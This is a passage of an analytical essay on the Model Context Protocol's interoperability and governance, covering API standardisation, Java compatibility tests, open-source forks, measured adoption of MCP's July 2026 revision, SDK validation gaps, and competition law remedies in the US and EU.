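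OpenAI made a larger change in March 2025, when it introduced the Responses API. In January 2026 it based a common specification on this newer interface. The Open Responses project describes a shared format for requests, answers and tool calls that should need little translation between suppliers. Masiero, in *Open Responses*, explains that each language model had needed its own adapter until then. Willison (2026), in *Open Responses*, had hoped for a specification of the older interface because so many products had copied it, but accepted that the newer one suited recent models better.

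The early adopters named by InfoQ (2026), including Hugging Face, OpenRouter and Ollama, mostly host, run or pass requests to models that other companies made, so a common format is obviously useful to them. Google, Anthropic and Meta still had their own formats, and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out that OpenAI would benefit if competitors had to adapt to its approach. Even with a common format, a developer who relies on OpenAI's built-in document search can't switch to another supplier unless that supplier also offers document search.

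In October 2026 OpenAI gave the AAIF a common format for such requests, so at least the shared text is now held outside the company. Developers could already switch suppliers long before that, because OpenAI's format was easy to copy and the company didn't stop anyone from copying it. But those who copied it had no say in what OpenAI changed next.

### The Java compatibility tests

A copy can be legal and still be hard to use if someone else controls the test that proves it is compatible. Under Java's rules, the company leading work on a specification had to provide a test kit. Developers whose independent version passed the tests received licences to any patents it could not avoid using. They could call their version compatible with Java only if it passed.

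The Apache Software Foundation began writing Harmony, its own open-source version of Java, in 2005. In August 2006 it asked Sun for the compatibility tests. According to the foundation, Sun was willing to supply them for free, but only on terms that limited where people could use the tested software. Someone could run Harmony on a desktop computer, but couldn't freely use the same software and computer inside a shopping-mall kiosk or an airport X-ray machine. An open-source licence can't include a restriction like that.

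Magnusson (2007), in *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, argued on Apache's behalf that Sun was breaking its own agreement with the companies and groups that developed Java. The agreement prohibited conditions that limited independent versions, and it required royalty-free patent licences for compatible ones. Magnusson also accused Sun of using such conditions to protect part of its commercial Java business. This is Apache's account, and no court ruled on it.

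Apache owned Harmony's code, so it could have released Harmony without the tests. But it could not have claimed compatibility, which was the purpose of the project, and Harmony's users would have had no assurance about patents.

Oracle kept Sun's policy after buying the company in 2010. That December, Java's executive committee approved the next version of the language on Oracle's terms. Apache resigned its seat, concluding in *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee* that Java's specifications were "proprietary technology" whose owner could set whatever terms it chose. Two individual members also resigned over the issue. IBM, Harmony's most important corporate supporter, had already moved its work to Oracle's open-source version of Java, and Apache closed Harmony in 2011.

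Android used Harmony's code libraries anyway, without passing the tests or calling itself Java. Oracle sued Google over patents as well as copyright, so Apache had been right to worry about patents, although a jury rejected those claims in 2012. Google could afford a lawsuit that lasted more than ten years, but few of Harmony's other users could have.

MCP has no such barrier, because its licence applies whether or not a product passes a test. One could still develop if large customers or the makers of assistants insisted on an official certificate and one organisation decided who could get it. A certificate isn't harmful in itself. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, for instance, certifies versions of Kubernetes using tests that anyone can run.

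### Three forks with corporate support

Companies have successfully forked several important programs after an owner changed the licence. In February 2021 Elastic put its search software, Elasticsearch, under terms that restricted competitors, and Amazon responded with a fork, OpenSearch. HashiCorp did the same in August 2023 with Terraform, which companies use to set up cloud services, and a group of Terraform users started OpenTofu. The owner of Redis, a fast data store, changed its licence in March 2024, and eight days later former contributors and their employers launched Valkey.

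In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) worked out who wrote the code for each fork. The table counts people who made at least ten changes to OpenSearch, or at least five to the other forks.

| Fork and period | Regular contributors | Largest company's share of added lines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch, first year | 9, of whom 7 at Amazon | Amazon, 80% |
| OpenSearch, year to September 2024 | 46, of whom 40 at Amazon | Amazon, 63% |
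| OpenTofu, first year | 31 at 11 organisations | Spacelift, 55% |
| Valkey, first six months | 29 at 10 companies | Google, 41%, mostly reformatting |

Valkey, a fork of Redis, started with the most experienced contributors. In the year before Redis changed its licence, 12 people from outside the Redis company made 54% of the changes to Redis. In the six months afterwards, no outsider made five or more changes. Eighteen of Valkey's first 29 regular contributors had worked on Redis. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) reports 52 contributors from 13 companies in Valkey's first full year.

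None of OpenTofu's regular contributors had worked on Terraform. But Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr sold services built around Terraform, so they had a strong reason to maintain an open version, and they wrote about 80% of the new lines of code. A fork evidently doesn't need the original programmers if companies are willing to pay new ones.

The evidence on adoption is weaker, and much of it comes from companies that sell the software or support for it. OpenLogic found that about half as many people used OpenSearch as Elasticsearch in 2024. *Terraform, OpenTofu and Pulumi* (2026) reports that around 12% of practitioners used OpenTofu in early 2026 and another 27% were evaluating it, but doesn't name the surveys behind these figures. Percona's *Key-Value Stores* reports that 75% of organisations were considering Valkey, based on 151 responses from mid-2024, when Valkey was a few months old. AWS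 sells Valkey as a service, but it should know what its own customers run. Its *Valkey turns two* reports that tens of thousands of them have since moved hundreds of thousands of clusters, or groups of servers, to Valkey.

Customers who stayed with the original products may have benefited from the forks too. Elastic restored an open-source licence in August 2024, and Redis followed in May 2025. The forks probably influenced both decisions, though HashiCorp has kept Terraform's licence restrictive despite the OpenTofu fork.

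These are also the cases in which forking succeeded. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to restrictive licences since 2018, but only five lasting forks, all made in response to licence changes at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. No lasting fork followed MongoDB's licence change in 2018. Users of the other projects had the same legal right to fork them, but nobody put enough money and staff into maintaining a fork.

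MCP, which is under a foundation, is less likely to need a rescue of this kind. In Dmitrenko's sample of 105 data and AI projects, 23 of the 61 controlled by a single company had a harmful change, such as a restrictive licence or the removal of features, between 2018 and May 2026. Only two of the 43 under foundations did. The sample isn't random, but foundations' charters may explain the gap. When the company behind NATS, a messaging system, tried to take it back from a foundation and change its licence in 2025, the foundation's charter prevented it.

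Of the two exceptions, Linkerd's case is closer to the risks MCP faces. Linkerd manages traffic between parts of an application and belongs to a foundation. In 2024 Buoyant, the company that employs its main developers, kept the source code open but made the stable, ready-to-use releases available only through a paid product. The foundation held Linkerd's trademark, but Buoyant could still decide how to distribute the releases it built.

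### Why a copied protocol needs both sides

A company can switch from Redis to Valkey without asking anyone. If its online shop keeps customers' baskets in Redis, it can install Valkey instead, and the shop's software will send the same commands as before. *Next Generation Cloud-native In-Memory Stores* (2025) rates Valkey as fully compatible with the Redis interface. It rates Garnet, another replacement, as 70% compatible and warns that applications using advanced Redis features would need substantial rewriting. Users could move to Valkey one at a time because its developers forked the program but kept the interface.

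Some problems with MCP can be solved the same way. If an assistant's developer shared OX Security's concern about unchecked commands, they could copy the official SDK and add a check. The assistant would still exchange the same messages with every server, so nobody else would have to change anything.

Both hosts and servers must support a fork that changes a protocol's messages. Suppose some server developers want to keep sampling, the deprecated MCP feature that lets a server use the host's language model. They can legally publish a complete specification that retains it and maintain their own SDKs, but sampling works only if the host responds to the server's request. Once Claude and other assistants drop the feature, these developers will have no hosts that can respond. Each developer also has little reason to adopt the fork before many others do.

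The browser makers' takeover of HTML was a fork of this harder kind, and it succeeded because they controlled the programs through which people saw the web. The makers of the largest assistants are in a similar position. If OpenAI forked MCP, server developers who adopted its version could reach ChatGPT's users immediately. A thousand small server developers could fork MCP together and still need an assistant that supported their version. The right to fork therefore gives OpenAI much more protection against Anthropic than it gives a small developer against either company.

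### Whether MCP could have a rival

Bucknall and colleagues think competing directly with MCP is probably infeasible, because so many companies already use it and the most likely backers of an alternative support MCP through the AAIF. They add that forking does not help people who depend on how the protocol works but never contribute to it.

Google and OpenAI, both leading members of the AAIF, cooperate on one protocol and compete on another when it suits them, so membership is weaker evidence of commitment to MCP than it may seem. In January 2026, a month after the foundation began, Google launched a shopping protocol that competed with OpenAI's. Neither protocol competed with MCP, so the launch doesn't show that Google would support an MCP rival.

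A rival also wouldn't need everyone to switch at once, because an adapter can translate between two protocols. With 10 applications and 100 tools, adding a second protocol to all of them would take 110 new implementations. If one adapter made the 100 existing MCP servers available in the new format, only the 10 applications would need new implementations. A single new assistant would need only its own implementation and the adapter. Language models already work this way to some extent. Their suppliers have kept different interfaces for years, and services such as OpenRouter let developers reach many models through a single interface.

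Adapters work best when the two protocols do nearly the same thing, which is also when there is least reason to leave MCP. A list of tools is easy to translate, but a sampling request is harder if the assistant on the other side has no way to answer it. The adapter could send the request to a model through its own account, which somebody would have to pay for. An adapter that handles private data may also need the user's logins, so its operator has to earn the trust of users and of every company whose server the adapter calls. Someone must also keep updating the adapter as both protocols change.

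Bucknall and colleagues are therefore probably right about a rival that differs greatly from MCP and that no major assistant supports. They seem too pessimistic about a close copy backed by Google or OpenAI, because such a copy could use adapters to reach existing servers while developers gradually moved. That possibility gives MCP's maintainers a reason to compromise with the large companies even if nobody forks the protocol. Small developers benefit only when one of those companies wants the same thing they do.

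## What measurements show about interoperability in practice

On 28 July 2026 MCP's maintainers released a revision that much existing software couldn't use. A client and a server can't connect if one supports only the new version and the other supports only older ones. Developers therefore faced a problem similar to a fork, although nobody had forked the protocol, because upgrading a program helps only if the program at the other end also supports the new version. Researchers have since tested a random sample of servers to find out how many had upgraded.

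### Why old and new software may not connect

Until July, every MCP connection began with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` message with its protocol version, name and capabilities, and the server replied with its own. A server on the internet could also issue a session identifier, which the client repeated in every later request. If a railway ran ten copies of its server to handle heavy traffic, a customer's second request might reach a copy with no record of the session. The railway therefore had to send all of that customer's requests to the same copy or give all ten copies access to shared session records.

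The new revision has no handshake and no session. Each request carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any of the ten copies can answer it. To keep track of a half-finished booking, the railway's server can return a reference number, which the model includes in the next tool call. The Model Context Protocol project described the change as one of the features developers had requested most, but warned that those who relied on session identifiers would have some work to do.

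Software can also support both versions. The table below follows the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026).

| | Old-only server | Server with both | New-only server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-only client | Works | Works | Fails |
| Client with both | Works | Works | Works |
| New-only client | Fails | Works | Works |

A server that supports only the new protocol version doesn't recognise `initialize`, so it returns an error, and an old client has no newer method to try. The specification advises such servers to list the versions they support in the error message, because the user may get no other explanation. An old server that receives the new kind of request may reject it, ignore it, or process it under the old rules.

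A client that supports both the new protocol and the old handshake tries the new protocol first and uses the handshake if that fails. This adds one round trip, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*. In the official TypeScript kit, however, developers have to turn this feature on. Even after they move to the new version of the kit, their clients still open with the old handshake by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. Model Context Protocol also notes that a server can serve old and new clients at the same address, though the kit lets the server's owner refuse the old ones.

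### How many servers have changed

Some large companies adapted within days. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that GitHub and Cloudflare had updated their servers and that most older clients could still connect to those servers. AWS says the gateway it sells, which passes messages between clients and servers, handles compatibility between versions for its customers. These companies can assign engineers to MCP, so their experience may differ greatly from a small developer's.

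In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took a random sample instead. On 24 October they found 31,326 active entries in the official registry with a usable web address for a remote server. They set aside 50 for a trial run, drew 1,000 of the rest at random, and tested them that day and again on 24 November. Each test sent the old `initialize` message and the new `server/discover` message, which asks a server what it supports. The researchers didn't log in or call any tools. They kept every address in the sample, even if it stopped responding.

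| Result | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first three rows contain the servers whose version the researchers could observe, 626 in October and 549 in November. Among these, the old-only share fell from 79.7% to 72.9%.

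Part of that fall came from failed connections to one host in November, not from upgrades. The failure removed 46 old-only servers from the count. Without the addresses it affected, the October share would have been 78.1%. The 422 addresses that were old-only in October and still gave a readable answer in November provide a better measure of upgrades. Of these, 27 (6.4%) had added the new protocol, and none had dropped the old one.

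Fewer than 27 developers upgraded independently, because 16 of the 27 addresses were under one domain. Wang and colleagues allow for such groups and give a 95% interval of 1.6% to 16.4% for the share of addresses that changed. In October, all 16 and one other had required a login for the new message but not for the old one, so they may already have supported the new protocol. Excluding every address that responded this way in October leaves 10 of 386 that changed, or 2.6%.

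Two dates can't establish a trend, but they allow a rough estimate of how long upgrades would take. If 6.4% of the remaining old-only servers upgraded each month, half would have upgraded after about ten and a half months (0.936^10.5 ≈ 0.5). At 2.6% a month, it would take about 26 months. The group of 16 also suggests that concentrated hosting, despite its risks, can speed up a change, because one operator can upgrade many servers at once. Earlier research found that a few large operators drove much of the early use of TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

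Slow upgrades are common in software. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 51 applications written in the programming language Python. About eight years after the release of Python 3, 49 of them still worked with Python 2. MCP's specification also sets no date for retiring the old protocol, so the owner of a working server has little reason to upgrade quickly.

### How many servers a client can reach

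By the November counts, a client that supported only the new version could connect to 149 of the 549 servers, the 123 that supported both versions and the 26 that supported only the new one. A client that supported only the old version could connect to 523, the same 123 plus the 400 that supported only the old one.

| Client | Reach in October | Reach in November |
|---|---|---|
| New protocol only | 127 of 626 (20%) | 149 of 549 (27%) |
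| Old protocol only | 597 of 626 (95%) | 523 of 549 (95%) |
| Both | 626 of 626 | 549 of 549 |

In November, an old-only client would have gained only 26 servers by adding the new protocol, while a new-only client would have gained 400 by adding the old one. This kind of lost compatibility causes what Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia", but here a client can avoid the loss with modest effort by supporting both versions.

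This arrangement also gives the makers of the main assistants some power. If they all stopped supporting the old protocol, the owners of about 73% of these servers would have to upgrade or lose those assistants' users. Server owners can't similarly force an assistant to upgrade unless many of them act together.

"Reach" here means only that a server gave a suitable answer to an opening message. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a tool call would then succeed, and they couldn't check which protocol a server supported if it required a login. In November, 275 of the 824 servers did. With the right credentials, a client that supports only the new protocol could reach 149 servers (18%) if none of those 275 supported it, or 424 (51%) if all of them did. The untested servers matter because services that hold private data, such as email and company files, normally require a login.

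The sample also leaves out private servers, servers that run on the user's own computer, and anything added to the registry after 24 October. It counts each server entry equally, however many people use the server, so the result can't be converted into a share of actual use. A publisher with many entries counts many times, but the result doesn't depend on a few publishers with long lists. When the researchers kept only one entry for each full host name, the old-only share in November was 68.3% instead of 72.9%.

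An earlier count found much less support for the new protocol. About four weeks after the July release, Sunkavalli tested a random panel of 400 servers from the same registry. According to Wang and colleagues, 188 of them gave usable answers, and only three of those (1.6%) supported the new protocol. The October figure is 20.3%, but the difference isn't a reliable measure of growth because many servers in the October panel were new. Of the 991 entries with a known history, 581 first appeared in the registry after Sunkavalli's test. The two studies also chose and counted servers differently.

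Sunkavalli's test included a control message, which helps to catch servers that seem to accept any message. The later study had no such control, but every server it counted as supporting the new protocol gave the correct version in its reply, so false positives probably don't explain much of the difference. Support has probably grown since August, by an unknown amount.

### What the official kits fail to check

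Two programs can support the same version of MCP and still disagree about which messages are valid. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript SDKs with the November 2025 specification. Its tests ended by 10 July, so the results describe that older version of the protocol.

The researchers first took rules from the machine-readable part of the specification and looked for a matching check in each kit's code. Where they found none, they gave the kit a message that broke the rule. For example, one field specifies how much weight a host should give to cost when it chooses a model. Its value must be between 0 and 1, but the Python kit accepted 1,001. For rules written in ordinary prose, a language model suggested places where a check might be missing, and the researchers examined each suggestion. Of the 39 suggestions, 5 were correct. The others were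 usually wrong because another part of the code did the checking.

The researchers confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. Seven occurred in both, so there were 25 different gaps. MCP's official test suite found none of them. Both kits passed all 42 applicable checks, because the suite mostly sends valid messages and tests how a running server responds.

Sun and colleagues then sent malformed data to 32 public servers from companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted an invalid website address and an invalid icon address during the handshake. They were stricter with requests to do something. Of the 21 servers that could handle a request to read a file or record, 15 rejected an invalid identifier, five searched for it and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted it.

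None of these results is a failed connection. A program that lacks a check accepts more messages, so two programs that lack checks may work well together, but problems can arise when one of them connects to a stricter program. Six of the gaps in message format occurred only in the Python kit and 11 only in the TypeScript kit, so a client's faulty message may work with a server built on one kit and fail with a server built on the other. Faulty web pages once caused the same problem between browsers.

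### Differences between applications

Most developers use the official kits, so gaps in those kits spread easily. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 81.1% used an official kit and 18.9% had their own client code. Developers who write their own client code avoid the kits' faults but may add others, and they have to program the July changes themselves. A language model did most of the sorting, and when the researchers checked 30 applications by hand, 96.5% of its labels were correct.

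Even with the same kit, applications can treat the same server differently, because MCP leaves many decisions to them. In this sample, 85.2% kept their list of servers in a file, but 30.7% of those used the most common file name, `mcp.json`. Another application may not find the file, so someone who switches may have to set up each connection again. Only 37.2% of the applications required a person to approve a tool call before it ran. A railway's booking tool might therefore wait for the customer's consent in one application and buy the ticket immediately in another.

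The sample doesn't include closed products such as ChatGPT. A developer who wants to reach the largest audiences needs to know which features each major assistant supports, including optional extensions. To be useful, a table of features by host would have to give the date and product version of each test and distinguish tested features from announced ones. For example, when ChatGPT first supported MCP Apps, results disappeared if a user reloaded the page, which a simple "yes" in the table would not have shown.

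*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that in August 2025 only 95 of 341 clients supported Streamable HTTP, then the recommended MCP method for connecting to servers over the internet. Such counts go out of date quickly, and this one is only a rough guide even to 2025 because the paper's introduction describes the clients' connection methods differently. Still, it suggests that clients were slow to change well before the July 2026 revision.

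People who use MCP at work report similar difficulties. Chen, Sun and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners at eight internet and financial companies for *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (2026). Many said their projects needed adapters because agent frameworks, such as LangGraph and ADK, define tools differently. All 20 said the hardest part of repairing a failure was finding where it had occurred.

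The same people all still called MCP critical or beneficial to their work. They also all said that the older method, connecting tools directly to each model, required repeated adaptation for different platforms. This is encouraging, but the interviews covered only people who already worked with MCP, so they left out companies that had tried it and given up.

Some of the complaints also seem to be about software other than MCP. For example, many participants said MCP chose the wrong tools because it matched keywords, but the host's model makes that choice. If experienced users can't tell which component is responsible, their reports can't show how often the protocol itself fails.

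### Telling delay from faults and refusal

An assistant may be unable to use a railway's server because the railway hasn't upgraded, because one of the programs has a fault, or because the railway has decided to block that assistant. The user may get the same error in all three cases, although each needs a different remedy.

Delay is the easiest to detect from outside, because a server that answers the old handshake but doesn't recognise the new message is evidently still using the old protocol. Wang and colleagues asked for the November 2025 version in each handshake. Of the 523 servers that answered in November 2026, 185 replied with an even older version, including 17 that named the one from November 2024, the month of MCP's release. Delay mattered less before July, because the handshake let both sides agree on an older version. The responses don't show why an owner hasn't upgraded, so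 some apparent delays may be deliberate.

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers bug reports from 279 popular projects that provide MCP servers written in Python. Of 3,282 reports, only 407 concerned MCP. The researchers set aside 24 whose cause they couldn't determine and gave the rest 419 labels, since one report could describe several faults.

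About 29% of the labels concerned the connection between host and server. Sometimes the host looked for the server program in the wrong place, and sometimes it sent a request before the server was ready. Only 13 labels described a direct mismatch in, for example, the connection type or message format. Many other problems were ordinary installation errors, such as a missing software library. The collection contains only problems that somebody reported and the developers later closed, so it is good evidence of the kinds of fault that occur but not of how often connections fail.

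Deliberate restriction is much harder to identify by sending messages. A server that admits only approved assistants may respond with the same demand for a login as a server that admits anyone with an account, so the 275 addresses that required a login in November may include both kinds. The owners of the 26 new-only servers may have chosen to refuse old clients, or the developers may have built the servers after July and not bothered to support the old handshake.

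Wang and colleagues ran one small test for unequal treatment. They asked servers for their tools twice. The client declared no optional capabilities in one request, and in the other it declared that it could ask the user questions. In November, each of the 108 servers that answered both requests returned the same tool names both times. But both requests came from the same research program, so the test couldn't have revealed a server that offered Claude more tools than ChatGPT.

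Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that tool lists no longer vary between connections, but a server can still vary them according to the caller's authorisation. Researchers could look for favouritism between assistants by opening the same account through two of them and comparing the tools and results each receives. If these differed, the researchers would still need the owner's terms or an explanation to rule out a fault. The clearest cases so far, Slack's limits on bulk use and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, became public through terms of service, letters and a lawsuit, and protocol tests alone would have missed most of the evidence that the companies acted deliberately.

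### Comparing protocols before and after a foundation

None of these studies compares interoperability before and after a foundation took over a protocol. Yue and Nagle did a before-and-after study of PyTorch, but they measured who contributed to the software, not how well products worked together. More contributors might improve compatibility, or they might add more optional features for everyone else to support.

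Comparing MCP's interoperability before and after its move to the AAIF in December 2025 would be misleading. The protocol's largest break in compatibility came seven months after the move, so tests of clients that support only the new version against old servers would show a sharp decline. But the maintainers kept their authority throughout, and they might have made the same change if Anthropic had still owned the protocol.

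A convincing study would run the same test before and after the transfer, both on MCP and on a similar protocol that stayed with its owner. Suppose 80% of randomly chosen client-server pairs could complete a tool call before the transfer and 86% a year later, while the figure for the other protocol rose from 70% to 74%. The estimated effect of the transfer would be (86 − 80) − (74 − 70) = 2 percentage points. This assumes that both protocols would otherwise have improved by the same amount, which is doubtful because MCP grew so fast. A2A is a poor comparison because Google gave it to the Linux Foundation only two months after releasing it.

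Researchers can still recover part of the earlier evidence because public package registries keep old releases of many clients and servers. A laboratory could install releases from November 2025 and test them in pairs, but it couldn't do this for remote servers whose owners have since replaced the software. Regular tests of a fixed panel, like the one Wang and colleagues plan to repeat in late December, would prevent the same loss of evidence when the next protocol comes under new control.

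Researchers could also use bug reports to compare how often developers had connection problems before and after the transfer, though they would have to allow for MCP's growing number of users. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides records, including bug reports and code changes from both periods, for 78,302 possible server projects and 16,165 projects that may use them. It also pairs projects with servers named in their configurations, but Tounoussi and colleagues haven't yet measured how accurate these 5,138 pairs are, and a configured server may never have run. The data end on 23 June 2026, before the July revision, so they could help to separate any effect of the transfer from that of the revision.

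## What competition law and public standards bodies can do

Courts can punish companies that misuse a standards organisation to block a competitor, and regulators can order some of the largest technology companies to let competitors in. Neither can easily help a developer whose only complaint is that too few people control MCP. Under American and European competition law, a company may hold a strong position, including control over a successful standard, as long as it doesn't gain or use that position unlawfully.

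### Two American cases on misused standards

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit organisation, publishes a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted by the time of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). One section covers devices that cut off the fuel when the water in a boiler runs low. According to the decision, McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers with a device that included a time delay.

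A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this section of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who also wrote the reply. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery. It suggested that a delay was dangerous, although a device placed high enough in the boiler could have one safely. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

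ASME later wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers stayed wary. Hydrolevel sued, and before trial it sold all its assets for salvage except the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held ASME liable because its officials had appeared to speak for it, even if ASME had neither approved their conduct nor gained from it. The court reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse, and that a narrower rule would encourage ASME to know as little as possible about what its committees did.

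If an MCP maintainer used the project's official channels to declare a competitor's product non-compliant, knowing that it complied, the competitor could cite *Hydrolevel* in a lawsuit against both the organisation behind MCP and the maintainer's employer. The rule that maintainers serve as individuals might not protect either defendant, since ASME's committee members were also volunteers.

The second case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), was about the pipes that carry electrical wires through buildings. Nearly all were steel when Indian Head began to sell plastic ones in 1980 and asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve them in its electrical code. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association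 and vote against it. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by four votes, 394 to 390.

Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, and a jury found that it acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic pipes were unsafe, which had some scientific basis because the plastic might release toxic fumes in a fire. The jury still found it liable and set damages at $3.8 million, which US antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. Allied Tube argued that it had a right to lobby, since many governments copied the code into law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence for harm that the code caused in the market independently of those laws. It added that an association can't make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that lack adequate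 safeguards.

That last point matters most for MCP and the AAIF. Under MCP's rules, the Lead Maintainers could appoint enough supporters to win a vote on the project's governance. If they did this to keep out a competitor's technology, it could still be unlawful even though the rules allowed it. A sincere concern about security wouldn't necessarily make it lawful.

Both cases therefore apply to authorship and foundation rules, but only when someone uses them to harm competition. A decision such as dropping sampling would be very hard to challenge this way, because it had sound technical reasons and named no competitor. Lawsuits are also slow. The Supreme Court ruled eleven years after ASME's letter, and MCP is only two years old.

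### The European conditions for agreements on standards

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain how the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements applies to cooperation between competitors. As in the previous version, an agreement on standards normally doesn't restrict competition if it meets all four of the conditions listed in *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. The table compares these conditions with the published rules of MCP and the AAIF.

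| Condition | MCP and the AAIF |
|---|---|
| Participation is unrestricted | In part. Anyone can suggest a change to MCP and companies can join the AAIF, but eight people vote on MCP and eight companies fill the AAIF's Technical Committee. |
| The procedure is transparent | Mostly. Proposals are public and anyone can watch the Technical Committee, but the published proposal to drop sampling gives no vote count. |
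| Nobody has to comply with the standard | Apparently met. Companies can ignore MCP or change their own copy. |
| Access is on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | Largely met. The licence is free, though it doesn't cover patents owned by outsiders. |

The governance of MCP and the AAIF matches the guidelines least well on participation. Under the guidelines, all competitors in the affected market should be able to take part in choosing the standard, and votes should be allocated in an objective, non-discriminatory way. Alibaba makes a competing assistant but can't buy an AAIF board seat of its own, and MCP's Lead Maintainers can appoint voting maintainers directly.

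The AAIF could point out that its board doesn't vote on MCP's text, that MCP's maintainers formally represent themselves, and that any competitor can use MCP for free. The current guidelines also give standards groups more flexibility to restrict participation than the old ones did, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines* notes. Keeping outsiders informed and consulting them can reduce the harm from such restrictions.

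If an agreement misses one of the conditions, the companies can't rely on the guidelines' general assurance and must consider its actual effects on competition, but missing a condition isn't itself a breach of EU law. For MCP, these effects include the large savings from a shared protocol. The conditions are still useful to critics because they give the AAIF a specific reason to open its top tier or explain why it can't. Like the American cases, they concern authorship and foundation rules and do little about directories or access.

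### Duties to interoperate under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals more directly with access. It imposes duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers, without requiring the Commission to first prove that each one harmed competition. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs an important service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

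The Commission named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The duties apply only to the services that the Commission lists for each company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in this first group. The law's categories include virtual assistants, so the Commission could in principle add ChatGPT if it decided that ChatGPT belongs in one of the categories and meets the tests.

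The most relevant duty requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the same operating system and virtual assistant features that its own services use, subject to necessary and proportionate security measures. For example, if users can activate Gemini by speaking to a locked Android phone, they should be able to activate a competing assistant the same way.

On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened a "specification" proceeding to define what this duty requires of Google for AI assistants on Android. A second proceeding covers Google's duty to share search data with competitors, including whether AI chatbot providers qualify to receive it. The procedure's six-month timetable put the deadline for both in late July. The Commission had used the same procedure for Apple, and in March 2025 told it how to open iPhone features to other companies' watches, headphones and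 similar devices. Apple challenged those decisions in court.

The duty to share features applies only to a gatekeeper's operating systems and virtual assistants. Amazon's marketplace is also on the Commission's list, but this duty gives Perplexity no right to shop there. A separate duty lets customers have their data sent continuously and free of charge to a company they choose. That might cover a list of past orders, but it wouldn't let an agent place a new one. The O'Reilly proposal would create a similar right to transfer an assistant's memory.

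Other DMA rules could apply to directories. Gatekeepers must offer fair terms of access to listed app stores and may not favour their own products in rankings. If the Commission treated ChatGPT's directory as an app store, OpenAI might have to justify its preference for plugins that do something its own products don't.

### Messaging, and the dispute over WhatsApp

The DMA's separate rule for messaging services has had modest results so far. Meta must let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger if they ask. It had to support messages between two people first, then group chats, and must support calls by September 2027. In November 2025, Meta announced that users of two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, could exchange messages with WhatsApp users in Europe who opted in. The better-known Signal and Threema had declined because they feared weaker privacy for their users.

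Under such a rule, if regulators had listed Google's chat service, Google could not simply have stopped its users from exchanging messages with outsiders when it replaced Google Talk. But the rule covers messaging between people, not AI assistants. In October 2025, Meta published new terms for businesses on WhatsApp that excluded assistants competing with its own, Meta AI. The DMA's messaging rule offered those competitors no remedy, so the authorities turned to ordinary competition law.

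Competition authorities acted quickly. The French Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms, which were due to take full effect on 15 January. The European Commission also opened a case in December. On 9 June 2026 it imposed interim measures requiring Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing assistants, at least until the investigation ends.

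The EU order came about eight months after Meta published its terms, while Google's appeals alone took eight years in the Android case. Interim measures can therefore help a start-up that might not survive a full investigation. But competition law generally offers this remedy for refusal of access only against a company that appears to be dominant, as Meta may be in messaging. A company with many competitors, such as a medium-sized project-planning service, can usually refuse access to anyone.

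### What the French competition authority recommends

The French opinion applies these ideas to AI agents in general. The Autorité de la concurrence consulted about 40 companies and other bodies, and its summary, *AI agents*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have a combined market share of more than 84%. This figure doesn't show whether any one of them is dominant, which would matter in a case like the one against Meta.

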